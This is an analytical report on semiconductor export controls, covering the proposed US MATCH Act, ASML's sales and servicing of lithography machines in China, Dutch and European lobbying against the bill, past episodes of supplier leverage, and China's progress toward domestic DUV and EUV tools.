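Two other measures in the same package concern AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, including to data centres in allied countries. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The Commerce Department took a first step towards such limits on remote use in November.

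### China's penalties for obeying foreign rules

China could use several laws to punish a company for following the MATCH Act. Under rules of January 2021, the Commerce Ministry can forbid people and companies in China to obey a foreign law that it judges to apply improperly outside the country that made it. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids any organisation to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets the injured company sue. The government also keeps a list of "unreliable entities", which it can bar from trading with or investing in China. The regulations and decrees of 2026 that IO+ and others describe add to these powers.

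If ASML had a contract to service SMIC's scanners and stopped because the US government refused permission, SMIC could sue ASML's Chinese subsidiary for its losses. The subsidiary could not expect a Chinese court to accept American law as an excuse. China's 2021 rules allow the subsidiary to ask the Commerce Ministry for an exemption from an order not to comply with American law, so the Chinese government could decide case by case how much to hurt a company it still needs.

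Beijing has used these powers sparingly. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA stopped much of their work at advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, and Beijing is not known to have punished any of them under the 2021 law for doing so. Beijing may have wanted to keep buying what they could still sell. A total ban would remove that reason for restraint, so this record is a weaker guide to what Beijing would do under the MATCH Act.

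ASML would be somewhat safer in a Chinese court if the Dutch government itself refused the licence. The company would then be obeying the law of its own country, and China's rules against foreign laws that reach too far would be harder to apply. But a Dutch refusal would make Chinese retaliation against the Netherlands more likely.

China has also copied the American rules for foreign products. In October 2025 it announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It planned case-by-case reviews for uses in advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. That November, before the threshold took effect, Beijing suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce with Washington. The same approach could cover a Dutch scanner because of the rare earths in its magnets, as American law covers it because of its chips.

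### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom were among the first countries to sign its declaration. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign then, and Taiwan took part as a guest. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

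The members agreed to cooperate on joint projects, reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". The declaration is not a treaty, and it does not commit them to control any particular machine, refuse any licence or stop servicing equipment in China. A member could therefore allow sales of ASML-type equipment against Washington's wishes without breaching a legal obligation under the declaration.

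Membership has also not changed how American law treats a country's exports. Exemption from the direct product rule for equipment depends on a country's export controls. South Korea, Singapore and Israel signed the declaration at the launch but are not exempt, while the Netherlands is exempt although it did not sign at the launch.

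## What supplying countries have gained and lost

Export law determines which government's licence a company needs, but governments bargain over what that law will be. Since 2019, supplying countries have often won extra time, money or an exemption in this bargaining, but they have rarely made a larger power drop its main demand. The episodes can be compared by what each side wanted, who threatened what, and who gave way. Dylan's three conditions for leverage may help explain the results: the other side cannot easily replace the supply, it would lose more than the supplier, and the supplier could withstand retaliation.

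### The Dutch talks with Washington, 2022–2024

Dylan spent a few weeks researching the talks over ASML's immersion DUV machines and interviewing former senior Dutch and American officials. He chose this case because leverage should be easiest to find there. If a country with ASML could not influence Washington, a country with a weaker position probably could not either. He coded the interviews by whether each person thought the Dutch would have acted at the same time without American pressure, and recorded their explanations for Washington's delay in imposing its own rules on ASML.

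The US government wanted the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its better immersion machines to China, but the Dutch had economic reasons to refuse. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and 70% of its immersion sales that year came from China. Dutch policy on China had hardened, but mainly to reduce dependence on Chinese imports. Interviews supported the view that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without US pressure. One former US official said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

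The Dutch seem to have received two things, one of which was an American sacrifice. In October 2022 Washington restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment, which hurt Lam Research most. The Dutch had long complained that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese fabs manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, called the restrictions a "down payment" to show allies that the United States had "skin in the game". A former official told Dylan they were a bet on winning Dutch agreement fairly quickly.

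The Dutch also gained time to keep selling to China. President Biden raised the issue with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal that month, but the Dutch did not issue their rule until June. In September they gave ASML licences to keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. If all 37 were immersion machines at about €70 million each, they were worth €2.6 billion, though some were probably cheaper models. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

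Dylan doubts that either gain shows leverage. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to hurt Chinese chip production, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. The licences surprised the Americans, one of whom said the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". The Dutch government was also surprised by how many machines ASML had sold to China, and in January 2024 it revoked licences for two models.

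He dismisses the timetable too quickly. A delay that both sides agree on in advance is still a concession if one of them wanted to move sooner, and many of the former US officials said they should have moved faster. The revocation also came too late to undo most of the gain. ASML said at the time that the revocation affected a small number of customers and would not materially change its 2023 results.

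Nobody outside the talks can check exactly what the Dutch promised. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Dutch might never publish some changes, such as a move from judging licence applications case by case to refusing them by default.

Dylan suggests that the Dutch may even have gained from the American rule of October 2023, which covered the older machines that the Dutch had not restricted. The rule let the Dutch tell Beijing that Washington was coercing them, which protected them from Chinese retaliation. This would help a government that had already decided to comply, but not one that wanted to keep selling.

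#### What the Americans feared

Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". Washington waited mainly because of the Biden administration's commitment to alliances. Some officials also said that allies might respond by designing American parts out of their machines, reducing American influence later. None of the former US officials mentioned a risk that the Dutch would retaliate.

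This is good evidence that Washington did not expect the Dutch to halt EUV deliveries. Dylan counted a reason if it came up at least once in an interview, so even a passing remark about retaliation would have been included. The finding also fits interviewees' views of the Dutch government. One said that using ASML as a weapon would take more risk than the Dutch had been prepared to accept, and another could not see them winning an exchange of retaliation. *Managing dual use technology in an era of great power competition*, a separate study of the Dutch case, describes the United States as the Netherlands' most important security partner and China as one of its most important trading partners. A Dutch threat against Washington would have risked the more important relationship to protect trade with China.

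It is weaker evidence that ASML gave the Dutch no influence at all. The worry about American parts concerned how an ally's companies would respond over years, not weeks. Washington is also unlikely to have worked so hard to court the Dutch if ASML had been based elsewhere. Interviewees from both countries recognised that Dutch control over ASML mattered, but they also credited a small group of skilled Dutch officials, the government's close contact with the company, and the personal attention of Rutte and his security adviser, Geoffrey van Leeuwen.

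The study has other limits. It was done in a few weeks, probably with only a few interviews. By the time the officials recalled these events, Chinese fabs had used DUV machines to make more advanced chips, which made Washington's early restraint look like a mistake. Former American officials may also be reluctant to admit that a small ally constrained them. And the case covers one administration, which waited mainly because it believed in alliances, and its successor might not share that belief.

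### Three governments that restricted supply

Japan, China and Taiwan have each gone further than the Dutch did and announced limits on supply during a dispute about something else.

#### Japan and South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: EUV photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean wafers) and a plastic film used in displays. The Japanese government cited poor South Korean export controls and a loss of trust. Most observers linked the decision to South Korean court rulings in late 2018 that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans who had been forced to work for them during Japan's colonial rule.

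The three materials were worth a few hundred million dollars a year, while South Korea exported well over $100 billion of chips in 2018, so a complete halt would have hurt South Korea far more than Japan. Japan never imposed one. It approved the first shipment of photoresist after about five weeks, and South Korean chip production did not stop. Seoul complained to the World Trade Organization and announced that it would end a military intelligence pact with Japan, but suspended that decision in November, hours before the pact would have expired, after heavy pressure from Washington.

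Almost four years later, South Korea made the concession that Japan wanted. In March 2023 a new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed that a South Korean foundation, rather than the Japanese companies, pay the victims. Ten days later, Japan agreed to lift the curbs. Yoon wanted better relations with Tokyo for many reasons, including North Korea's missiles, so the curbs probably explain little of his decision.

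Japan lost business after restricting exports to South Korea. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2022, according to South Korean trade statistics. Imports of Japanese photoresist held up much better because it is harder to replace. This suggests that a country loses the most business when it restricts products in which its position was already weakest.

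#### China and the Netherlands

China's pressure over Nexperia in 2025 worked much faster. The Dutch government took control of important decisions at the company on 30 September, and on 4 October Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. About 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging. The Dutch economy minister suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

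When the Dutch minister backed down, Nexperia's Chinese owner did not regain control, because the Amsterdam court's suspension of the company's Chinese chief executive stayed in force. The European side of the company had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in October, and the two sides were still in dispute after the minister's reversal. Each side ran only part of the production process and could not quickly replace the other's part.

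The United States was involved at both the beginning and the end of the dispute. Court documents showed that American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape US trade restrictions. The Dutch government said it had acted on its own concerns about the company. Chinese exports began to resume after President Trump met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, and the White House listed them among China's commitments, so the Dutch recovered their supply partly through a bargain between the United States and China.

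#### Taiwan and South Africa

Taiwan's attempt was the smallest. In September 2025 it announced that exports of 47 chip-related products to South Africa would need prior approval. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and told it to leave Pretoria, the capital. Taiwan attributed this to Chinese pressure. Two days later Taiwan paused the measure because South Africa had asked for talks.

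Taiwan reportedly sold South Africa only about $4 million of chips directly in 2024. Most Taiwanese chips reach countries like South Africa inside phones, cars and computers assembled elsewhere, and Taiwan's rule would not have stopped those. South African officials also noted that their country supplies palladium and similar metals to the chip industry. Taiwan got talks, but South Africa did not announce that Taiwan's office could stay where it was. Controlling a chokepoint gives a supplier much more direct power over countries that make accelerators and servers than over those that only buy finished products.

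### Taiwan and South Korea bargain over tariffs

Taiwan and South Korea were the ones under pressure in their dealings with Washington. President Trump announced tariffs of 32% on Taiwanese goods and 25% on South Korean goods in April 2025. He exempted chips but promised separate tariffs on them.

Taiwan's negotiators got the US tariff on its goods down to 15% in January 2026. In return, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the companies' investment included $100 billion that TSMC had already pledged in 2025. Taiwan had earlier rejected his proposal that each country make half of the chips Americans buy.

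The 15% tariff rate is poor evidence that chips gave Taiwan leverage. Japan, South Korea and the EU got the same rate, and so did Switzerland, which has no comparable position in chips. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind these deals, which also made the rate worth less.

A Taiwanese company that builds a fab in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of any future chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times once the fab is finished. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterward. It would have to keep building to keep the larger allowance. Taiwan gained a valuable exemption, but its companies earn it by moving production out of Taiwan, which weakens the position in chipmaking that makes the exemption valuable.

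Taiwan may have benefited from American buyers' dependence on it without making any threat. In August 2025 Trump spoke of a chip tariff of about 100%. The tariff he imposed in January 2026 was 25%, covered only a narrow group of advanced chips, and exempted those for American data centres. Washington had its own reasons to hold back, because a tariff on Nvidia's accelerators would mostly have taxed American AI companies. This fits Poitiers and Schenk's modest argument about Europe, that other countries avoid harming a supplier they need.

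South Korea bargained mainly with shipbuilding, offering $150 billion for the American industry as part of a $350 billion investment package, and in July 2025 Washington agreed to a 15% tariff. In October the two sides capped the cash part of the package at $20 billion a year because Seoul feared that faster payments would drain its foreign currency. Washington also promised South Korean chips terms no worse than those it might give a country with at least as much chip trade. In practice this meant Taiwan, which was still negotiating, so South Korea would benefit from any better chip terms Taiwan obtained.

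South Korea's role in memory did not stop Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China from losing their special status under US export rules. Washington had its own reason not to close the plants, since closing them would have raised memory prices for American buyers.

South Korea also secured chips at the end of October 2025, when Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 accelerators to the South Korean government and companies including Samsung and SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix. This is the closest a supplying country has come to using its position in the supply chain to get AI compute, but the buyers are paying for the accelerators and the US government conceded nothing. Earlier that year, according to press reports, the United States had also reached a preliminary agreement that could let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Emirates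 offered money and energy but performed no important step in chipmaking.

### How far the three conditions explain the results

The table applies the conditions to all six episodes.

| Supplier and other side | Hard to replace? | Would the other side lose more? | Could the supplier withstand retaliation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and United States, 2022–2024 | Yes for EUV, partly for immersion | In money, not as a share of GDP | Probably not | Months of extra sales, then compliance |
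| Japan and South Korea, 2019–2023 | Photoresist mostly, hydrogen fluoride less | Yes | Yes | No concession for almost four years |
| China and Netherlands, 2025 | For several weeks or months | Yes | Yes | Dutch order suspended; court measures stayed |
| Taiwan and South Africa, 2025 | Yes, but few direct purchases | Little at stake for either | Probably | Talks |
| Taiwan and United States, 2025–2026 | Yes | In money, not as a share of GDP | No | Chip exemption in return for investment |
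| South Korea and United States, 2025 | Yes for HBM | Probably | No | Promise of equal treatment on chips |

The Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan kept at least part of their technical leverage in dealing with Washington, but none could replace American protection in the time a trade dispute lasts. CSIS (2025) still described all five as controlling key chokepoints after Washington widened its export controls again in December 2024.

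The two cases outside US influence are less clear-cut. China met all three conditions and got a quick result. Japan came close to meeting them but did not succeed, probably because giving way would have required the South Korean government to abandon its own courts and the victims of forced labour. This supports the objection that the conditions leave out what each side would lose by giving way. Six episodes are also too few to separate the effect of a chokepoint from the effect of a country's size.

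### The European campaign against the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act tests the Dutch position under an administration more willing to press its allies. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales, or roughly €9 billion, to come from China, and a full ban would put much of that at risk. ASML took in €27 billion from China over the previous three years, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

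#### Persuasion from June to September

The Dutch government first tried persuasion. In June, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma flew to Washington, where other cabinet members had already gone to discuss the bill. He met Lutnick and Francis Brooke, the deputy treasury secretary, and told the press that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction. Lutnick had just told ASML of concerns that one of its most advanced machines had reached China, which ASML denied.

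On the same trip, Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains that the Netherlands had not joined at its launch. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that he did so while lobbying against the bill. Sjoerdsma expected membership to help Dutch companies and strengthen the country's trading position, but Washington promised nothing on ASML in return. Membership also gave the two governments another place to negotiate, but it left the dispute over the bill unresolved, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026).

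Events that month also showed how exposed Europe was to American pressure outside the chip industry. Trump demanded that the EU complete its tariff agreement with the United States by 4 July or face 25% tariffs on cars and car parts. The European Parliament approved the deal in an emergency vote (Huang, 2026, *EU fast-tracks US tariff deal, adds three Trump safeguards*). The EU added three safeguards against further tariff increases but met the American deadline.

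In late September Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a compromise, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). The bill had been waiting in Congress since the spring. The delay is weak evidence of Dutch influence, because Congress had left several bills on chip sales to China unfinished for more than a year, according to *The Economist*'s article in the Hindustan Times.

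#### November and the search for allies

The mood changed in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days in a scandal that raised fears about Chinese access to the company's technology. Congressional leaders moved to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Jetten blamed the Nvidia affair for the shift and called the act disproportionate and unacceptable. According to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*, his government's priority became separating the two bills, because there was no chance that Congress would reject the defence budget.

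Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policy. He also said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had visited Beijing the day before. On 27 November, ten Dutch lawmakers proposed that the government urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's reach over foreign companies (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*).

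The Commission objected publicly three days later, after a meeting of EU trade ministers (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at the meeting, according to Xinhua, and Zeiss warned that the American measures could disrupt global chip supply chains. UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker* also lists Ireland as a supporter.

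This was much more support than the Dutch had in 2023, when a proposal to use the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument failed. The support did not commit the other governments to retaliate. France's trade minister said the EU would not rush to take a position while Congress was still considering the bill. A Polish deputy minister urged the EU and the United States to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other.

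*Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that Brussels was considering retaliation. Before the EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, at least 15 of its 27 governments, representing 65% of its population, would have to agree that the United States was coercing a member state. The Netherlands and its six named supporters have about 46% of the population. Even if all seven followed their complaints with votes for that finding, they would need at least eight more governments.

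Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, joined the ministers' meeting by video. He was willing to keep talking about the bill but stressed that it came from Congress. The EU also wanted the United States to respect the 15% limit on tariffs that the two sides had agreed in 2025. The week before the meeting, the US government had announced new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, according to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026). European retaliation over ASML could have put the 15% limit at risk, and with it far more trade than ASML's sales to China.

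The bill also targets Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, so Japan was an obvious partner outside Europe. When Jetten described whom the Dutch were working with, he did not mention Japan by name, only the Commission, France, Germany and "everyone with a stake in this".

#### The result by early December

The campaign had not separated the two bills. Eastland reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the MATCH Act in the defence package. The main concession was the softer rule on servicing, which Eastland calls a small win for the industry without saying who secured it. ASML, other toolmakers and the Dutch government had objected to the original ban, but American officials may simply have wanted more discretion.

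Nvidia did better with Congress a year earlier. With White House support, it led a successful campaign to remove from the 2025 defence package a bill that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. One senator said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The White House's support may have mattered more than the money, and the Dutch had no comparable ally in Washington.

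The Dutch have not publicly threatened to withhold anything from American customers. In Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*, Prime Minister Jetten argues that both the United States and China depend on Europe for lithography, and he shares ASML's view that too many restrictions would spur Chinese innovation. He appeals to an American interest in keeping ASML strong, but this is a claim about the future, so members of Congress can reject it without immediate consequences.

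Jetten planned to put this to Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Eastland reported that Congress might release the defence package a week or more before then, and that the bills had just moved past the stage at which the White House normally seeks its last changes. The Dutch probably had a better chance of getting a promise about how the administration would use the law, because its officials would negotiate with allies before imposing controls and would decide which machines ASML could service.

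## Do export controls speed up Chinese production?

Jetten's warning that too many restrictions would spur Chinese innovation contains two claims, that China will build its own machines sooner if it cannot buy ASML's and that this matters more than any delay the restrictions cause. Controls have covered EUV machines for seven years and the best DUV machines for three, so there is some evidence on both claims.

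### How SMIC makes AI chips without EUV

An immersion scanner can print lines about 38 nanometres wide in one exposure, but the finest lines in a 7-nanometre chip are about half that width. China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes these finer lines by multiple patterning. It can split a layer between several masks and print and etch each part in turn. It can also print widely spaced lines, coat them with a thin film and remove the lines, leaving only the film on their sides. Each printed line then leaves two thinner ones, and repeating the process leaves four. This second method needs fewer exposures but more deposition and etching, which is why the Dutch complained about American sales of tools for those steps.

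*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report that argues for tighter controls, estimates how much less efficiently SMIC makes advanced chips than TSMC. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and SMIC has to repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. Each wafer therefore takes one and a half to two times as many scanner hours as at TSMC, which uses EUV. SMIC's 5-nanometre process reportedly costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%.

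*The Economist* reported in the Hindustan Times that SMIC's yield was about 40%, half the usual figure. At that yield, SMIC needs three to four times as much scanner time per good chip as TSMC.

The table assumes that SMIC has to supply the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei reportedly wants in 2026. A wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, roughly the reported size of Huawei's Ascend 910B. The table also assumes 120 exposures per wafer, all on immersion machines, which is deliberately high, and that each machine makes 1.2 million exposures a year, half its theoretical maximum.

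| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers for 1.6 million dies | Immersion machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 | 25,000 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 32 | 50,000 | 5 |
| 20% | 16 | 100,000 | 10 |

The numbers in the last column are small compared with China's stock of more than 300 immersion machines. Huawei's target would occupy about five of them. The real number is higher because fabs need spare machines and SMIC also makes phone chips, but even ten times as many dies would need only about 50 machines. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the roughly 90 immersion machines China bought in 2024 could process several million 7-nanometre wafers.

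They treat this as a reason to stop further sales. It is also a reason to doubt that banning new machines would limit Huawei's output soon, since SMIC could move machines from ordinary chips to AI chips. For now, low yields and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory seem to limit that output more than the supply of machines does.

### ASML's sales and the machines already in China

ASML publishes China's share of its system sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades. China's share of total revenue can also be calculated from ASML's accounts, and reports often mix the two. Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog-fueled surge* (2026) gives China's share of total revenue as 29% in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, but the 2023 and 2025 figures are shares of system sales.

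| Year | China's share of system sales | China's share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | 14% |
| 2023 | 29% | 26% |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% | about 30% (calculated) |
| 2026 | about 20% expected | 19% for January to September |

*The Economist* does not say how it reached 19%, so both 2026 figures may be shares of system sales. The Vanguard USA reports that China's share of system sales rose from 14% in the second quarter to 23% in the third.

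The controls explain part of the 2023 surge in Chinese imports of Dutch lithography machines. Shortly before the Dutch rules took effect, Shen reported in *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* that these imports had reached $2.58 billion in the first seven months of the year, more than ASML had projected for all of 2023. But unfilled orders also contributed, according to a message from Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, that T0@st posted on the hardware site TechPowerUp. Wennink said Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years, and ASML could supply them when other customers postponed deliveries.

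Chinese demand has also continued after the rush. In July 2025, ASML forecast that China would provide about a quarter of its sales that year, but China provided more. In October, ASML (2025) warned that its Chinese sales would fall significantly in 2026. China's share fell, but total sales grew so fast that 20% of them would still be about €9 billion, compared with €10.2 billion in 2024.

IO+ puts the number of ASML's DUV machines in Chinese fabs at more than 300, and *The Economist* at no fewer than 340, more than double the total at the end of 2023. Both probably count only immersion machines, because China must have received more than 200 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide that year, 129 of them immersion models. Most of its dry machines, which print without the film of water, also went to China, according to the House Select Committee on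 the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. ASML's China manager once gave a figure of about 1,400, but Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* says that this included measuring machines.

### Chinese toolmakers and memory

The research firm Bernstein, cited in *The Economist*, estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment sold in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. China's semiconductor industry association gives a higher figure, 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Nobody outside the industry can measure the share precisely. For 2023, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives 9.6%, while Bernstein estimated 15%.

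The average covers large differences between types of tool. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, Chinese companies supplied more than 40% of etching and deposition tools in 2025 and 25% of measuring tools. In lithography they supplied 18%, mostly machines for packaging and older chips. The Chinese company Naura has become the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales, yet in March 2026 its head joined other industry leaders in calling the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

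China's most important new lithography company is Shanghai Aishengna, which the state set up in 2023. It took in engineers from two older ventures, Yuliangsheng, which has links to Huawei, and SMEE, the long-standing state champion. The Next Web's *China’s homegrown DUV chip tool now has a name* describes its immersion machines as still far from matching ASML's. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes around 130 a year. The first were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing.

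Engineers compare the design to a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. Aishengna has not published its own machine's speed or overlay. Late deliveries of components, many of them from Japan, have held back output, which gives Japan some power over China's attempt to replace Dutch machines.

Memory is a separate obstacle, because American limits on HBM sales leave Huawei dependent on stockpiles and domestic supply. Huawei announced accelerators with its own HBM designs in September 2025. The version planned for early 2026 has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second and a later one has 4, compared with 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell B200. CXMT was reportedly preparing to make HBM3, two generations behind the HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin. Neither Huawei nor CXMT has published its yields.

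CXMT has grown quickly without EUV. It should reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020 and about 25,000 short of Micron, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. But its finer memory chips need immersion multiple patterning, so its expansion depends on scanners far more than Huawei's processor output does. Because ordinary memory prices are so high, CXMT has little commercial reason to give up wafers for HBM, though the government could press it to.

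### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet printed a chip. Huawei reportedly coordinates the programme, which has more than 3,000 researchers. The government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

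Much work remains on the light source. One Chinese team has reached around 100 watts, while ASML's production machines use roughly 600. At a sixth of the power, each exposure takes about six times as long if the resist needs the same dose.

The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates when Chinese machines will be good enough for large-scale production. It compares China's EUV prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. TSMC began commercial 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and adding that interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A second method, which compares how long each country's industry has worked on EUV, gives 2038 to 2044. For immersion machines able to make 7-nanometre chips in volume, the two methods together give 2032 to 2038.

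These dates are consistent with Reuters' 2030 date, because printing some working chips is far easier than running a fab. The dates may still be too late, because the forecast is based on one company's history, and ASML had to discover which approaches worked. Chinese engineers already know this, and they can hire former ASML staff and draw on state funding. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and Trumpf, which were already leaders in their fields, and on TSMC's engineers to test its machines. China's resist makers supply less than 1% of the domestic market even for resists used with older DUV light. Commercial EUV production by 2030 would require China to do in about five years what took ASML at least 12.

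ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that major Chinese competition was still unlikely. He said losing access to ASML's machines would give China "a lot more motivation", but that it would still have a very long way to go (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*).

### The claim that an EUV machine reached China

China could use EUV without building its own machine if it had obtained one of ASML's. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's senior executives that Washington believed one could be operating there. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any component designed specially for one. It said each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so nobody could move or run one unnoticed. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine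 reached China* that American officials declined to show evidence, citing its sensitivity.

ASML's denial seems more credible than the accusation, at least for a complete machine, but a shipment of parts is easier to believe. The Shenzhen prototype reportedly contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and others bought second-hand through intermediaries, and American officials also accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment. Evidence of such parts could explain the officials' suspicion even if no machine left a customer's fab.

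### What an end to servicing would do

IO+ estimates that Chinese fabs would suffer within 12 to 18 months if maintenance stopped, while FDD Action expects it to take a few years. Fedasiuk and Torres say the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, so problems could begin after the first missed visit. Production of the large dies in AI accelerators would suffer first.

Under the earlier yield formula, a 40% yield on a 665-square-millimetre die implies about 1.4 defects per 1,000 square millimetres. If worse alignment and dirtier optics raised the defect rate by half, the yield would fall to about 25%. On a 50-square-millimetre chip for a car or appliance, the same increase would lower the yield only from about 93% to 90%.

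SMIC could make up for the lower yield by starting 60% more wafers, and according to the calculation in the table, it has enough scanners to do so. It would probably also strip some machines for parts to keep others running. A servicing ban would therefore raise the cost of Chinese AI chips well before it stopped their production, unless a part that China could not make began to fail across the fleet. The most likely such parts are the lasers and precision optics, where Chinese substitutes are weakest.

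American toolmakers had to stop servicing advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, but SMIC has kept making 7-nanometre chips with their etching and deposition tools. This suggests that Chinese fabs might also be able to keep lithography scanners running without the manufacturer's help, but the evidence is far from conclusive because scanners are much harder to maintain.

Chinese fabs already upgrade the stages, optics and sensors of older ASML machines through independent engineers and secondary suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. The lithography specialist Lithos Graphein expects Aishengna to hire ASML's local engineers and take over the machines, which would give the fabs even better help. Export law can hardly stop Chinese engineers in Shanghai from changing employers, though it can stop ASML from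 sending parts.

A reasonable guess is that a complete servicing ban would do little for six months, reduce yields noticeably after about a year, and force fabs to retire machines over the following two to five years.

### What the controls can take credit or blame for

China's push to build its own chipmaking machines began before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. The 2015 roadmap for the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" set toolmaking targets, including domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China missed the immersion target by a year or more, and the EUV project is at best on schedule. So far, the controls have not put China ahead of the schedule it set before them, though governments often set targets that they do not expect to meet.

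CSIS also collected data on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. This spending grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021, as the controls tightened. One possible reason for the slowdown is that the 2022 rules cut Chinese toolmakers off from American components and advice. Another is that Chinese fabs were buying so many foreign machines in advance that they had less money for domestic ones. CSIS accepts that its data cannot settle the matter. The sample also leaves out SMEE and the companies around Huawei, which matter most for lithography.

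The evidence that controls changed behaviour is strongest for Chinese customers. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working to remove American equipment from its production, although no significant controls applied to it yet. After Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, it turned to supporting Chinese toolmakers, and the companies behind Yuliangsheng's scanner were founded in the next two years. Before then, Chinese fabs had mostly refused to use domestic lithography machines because ASML's were better.

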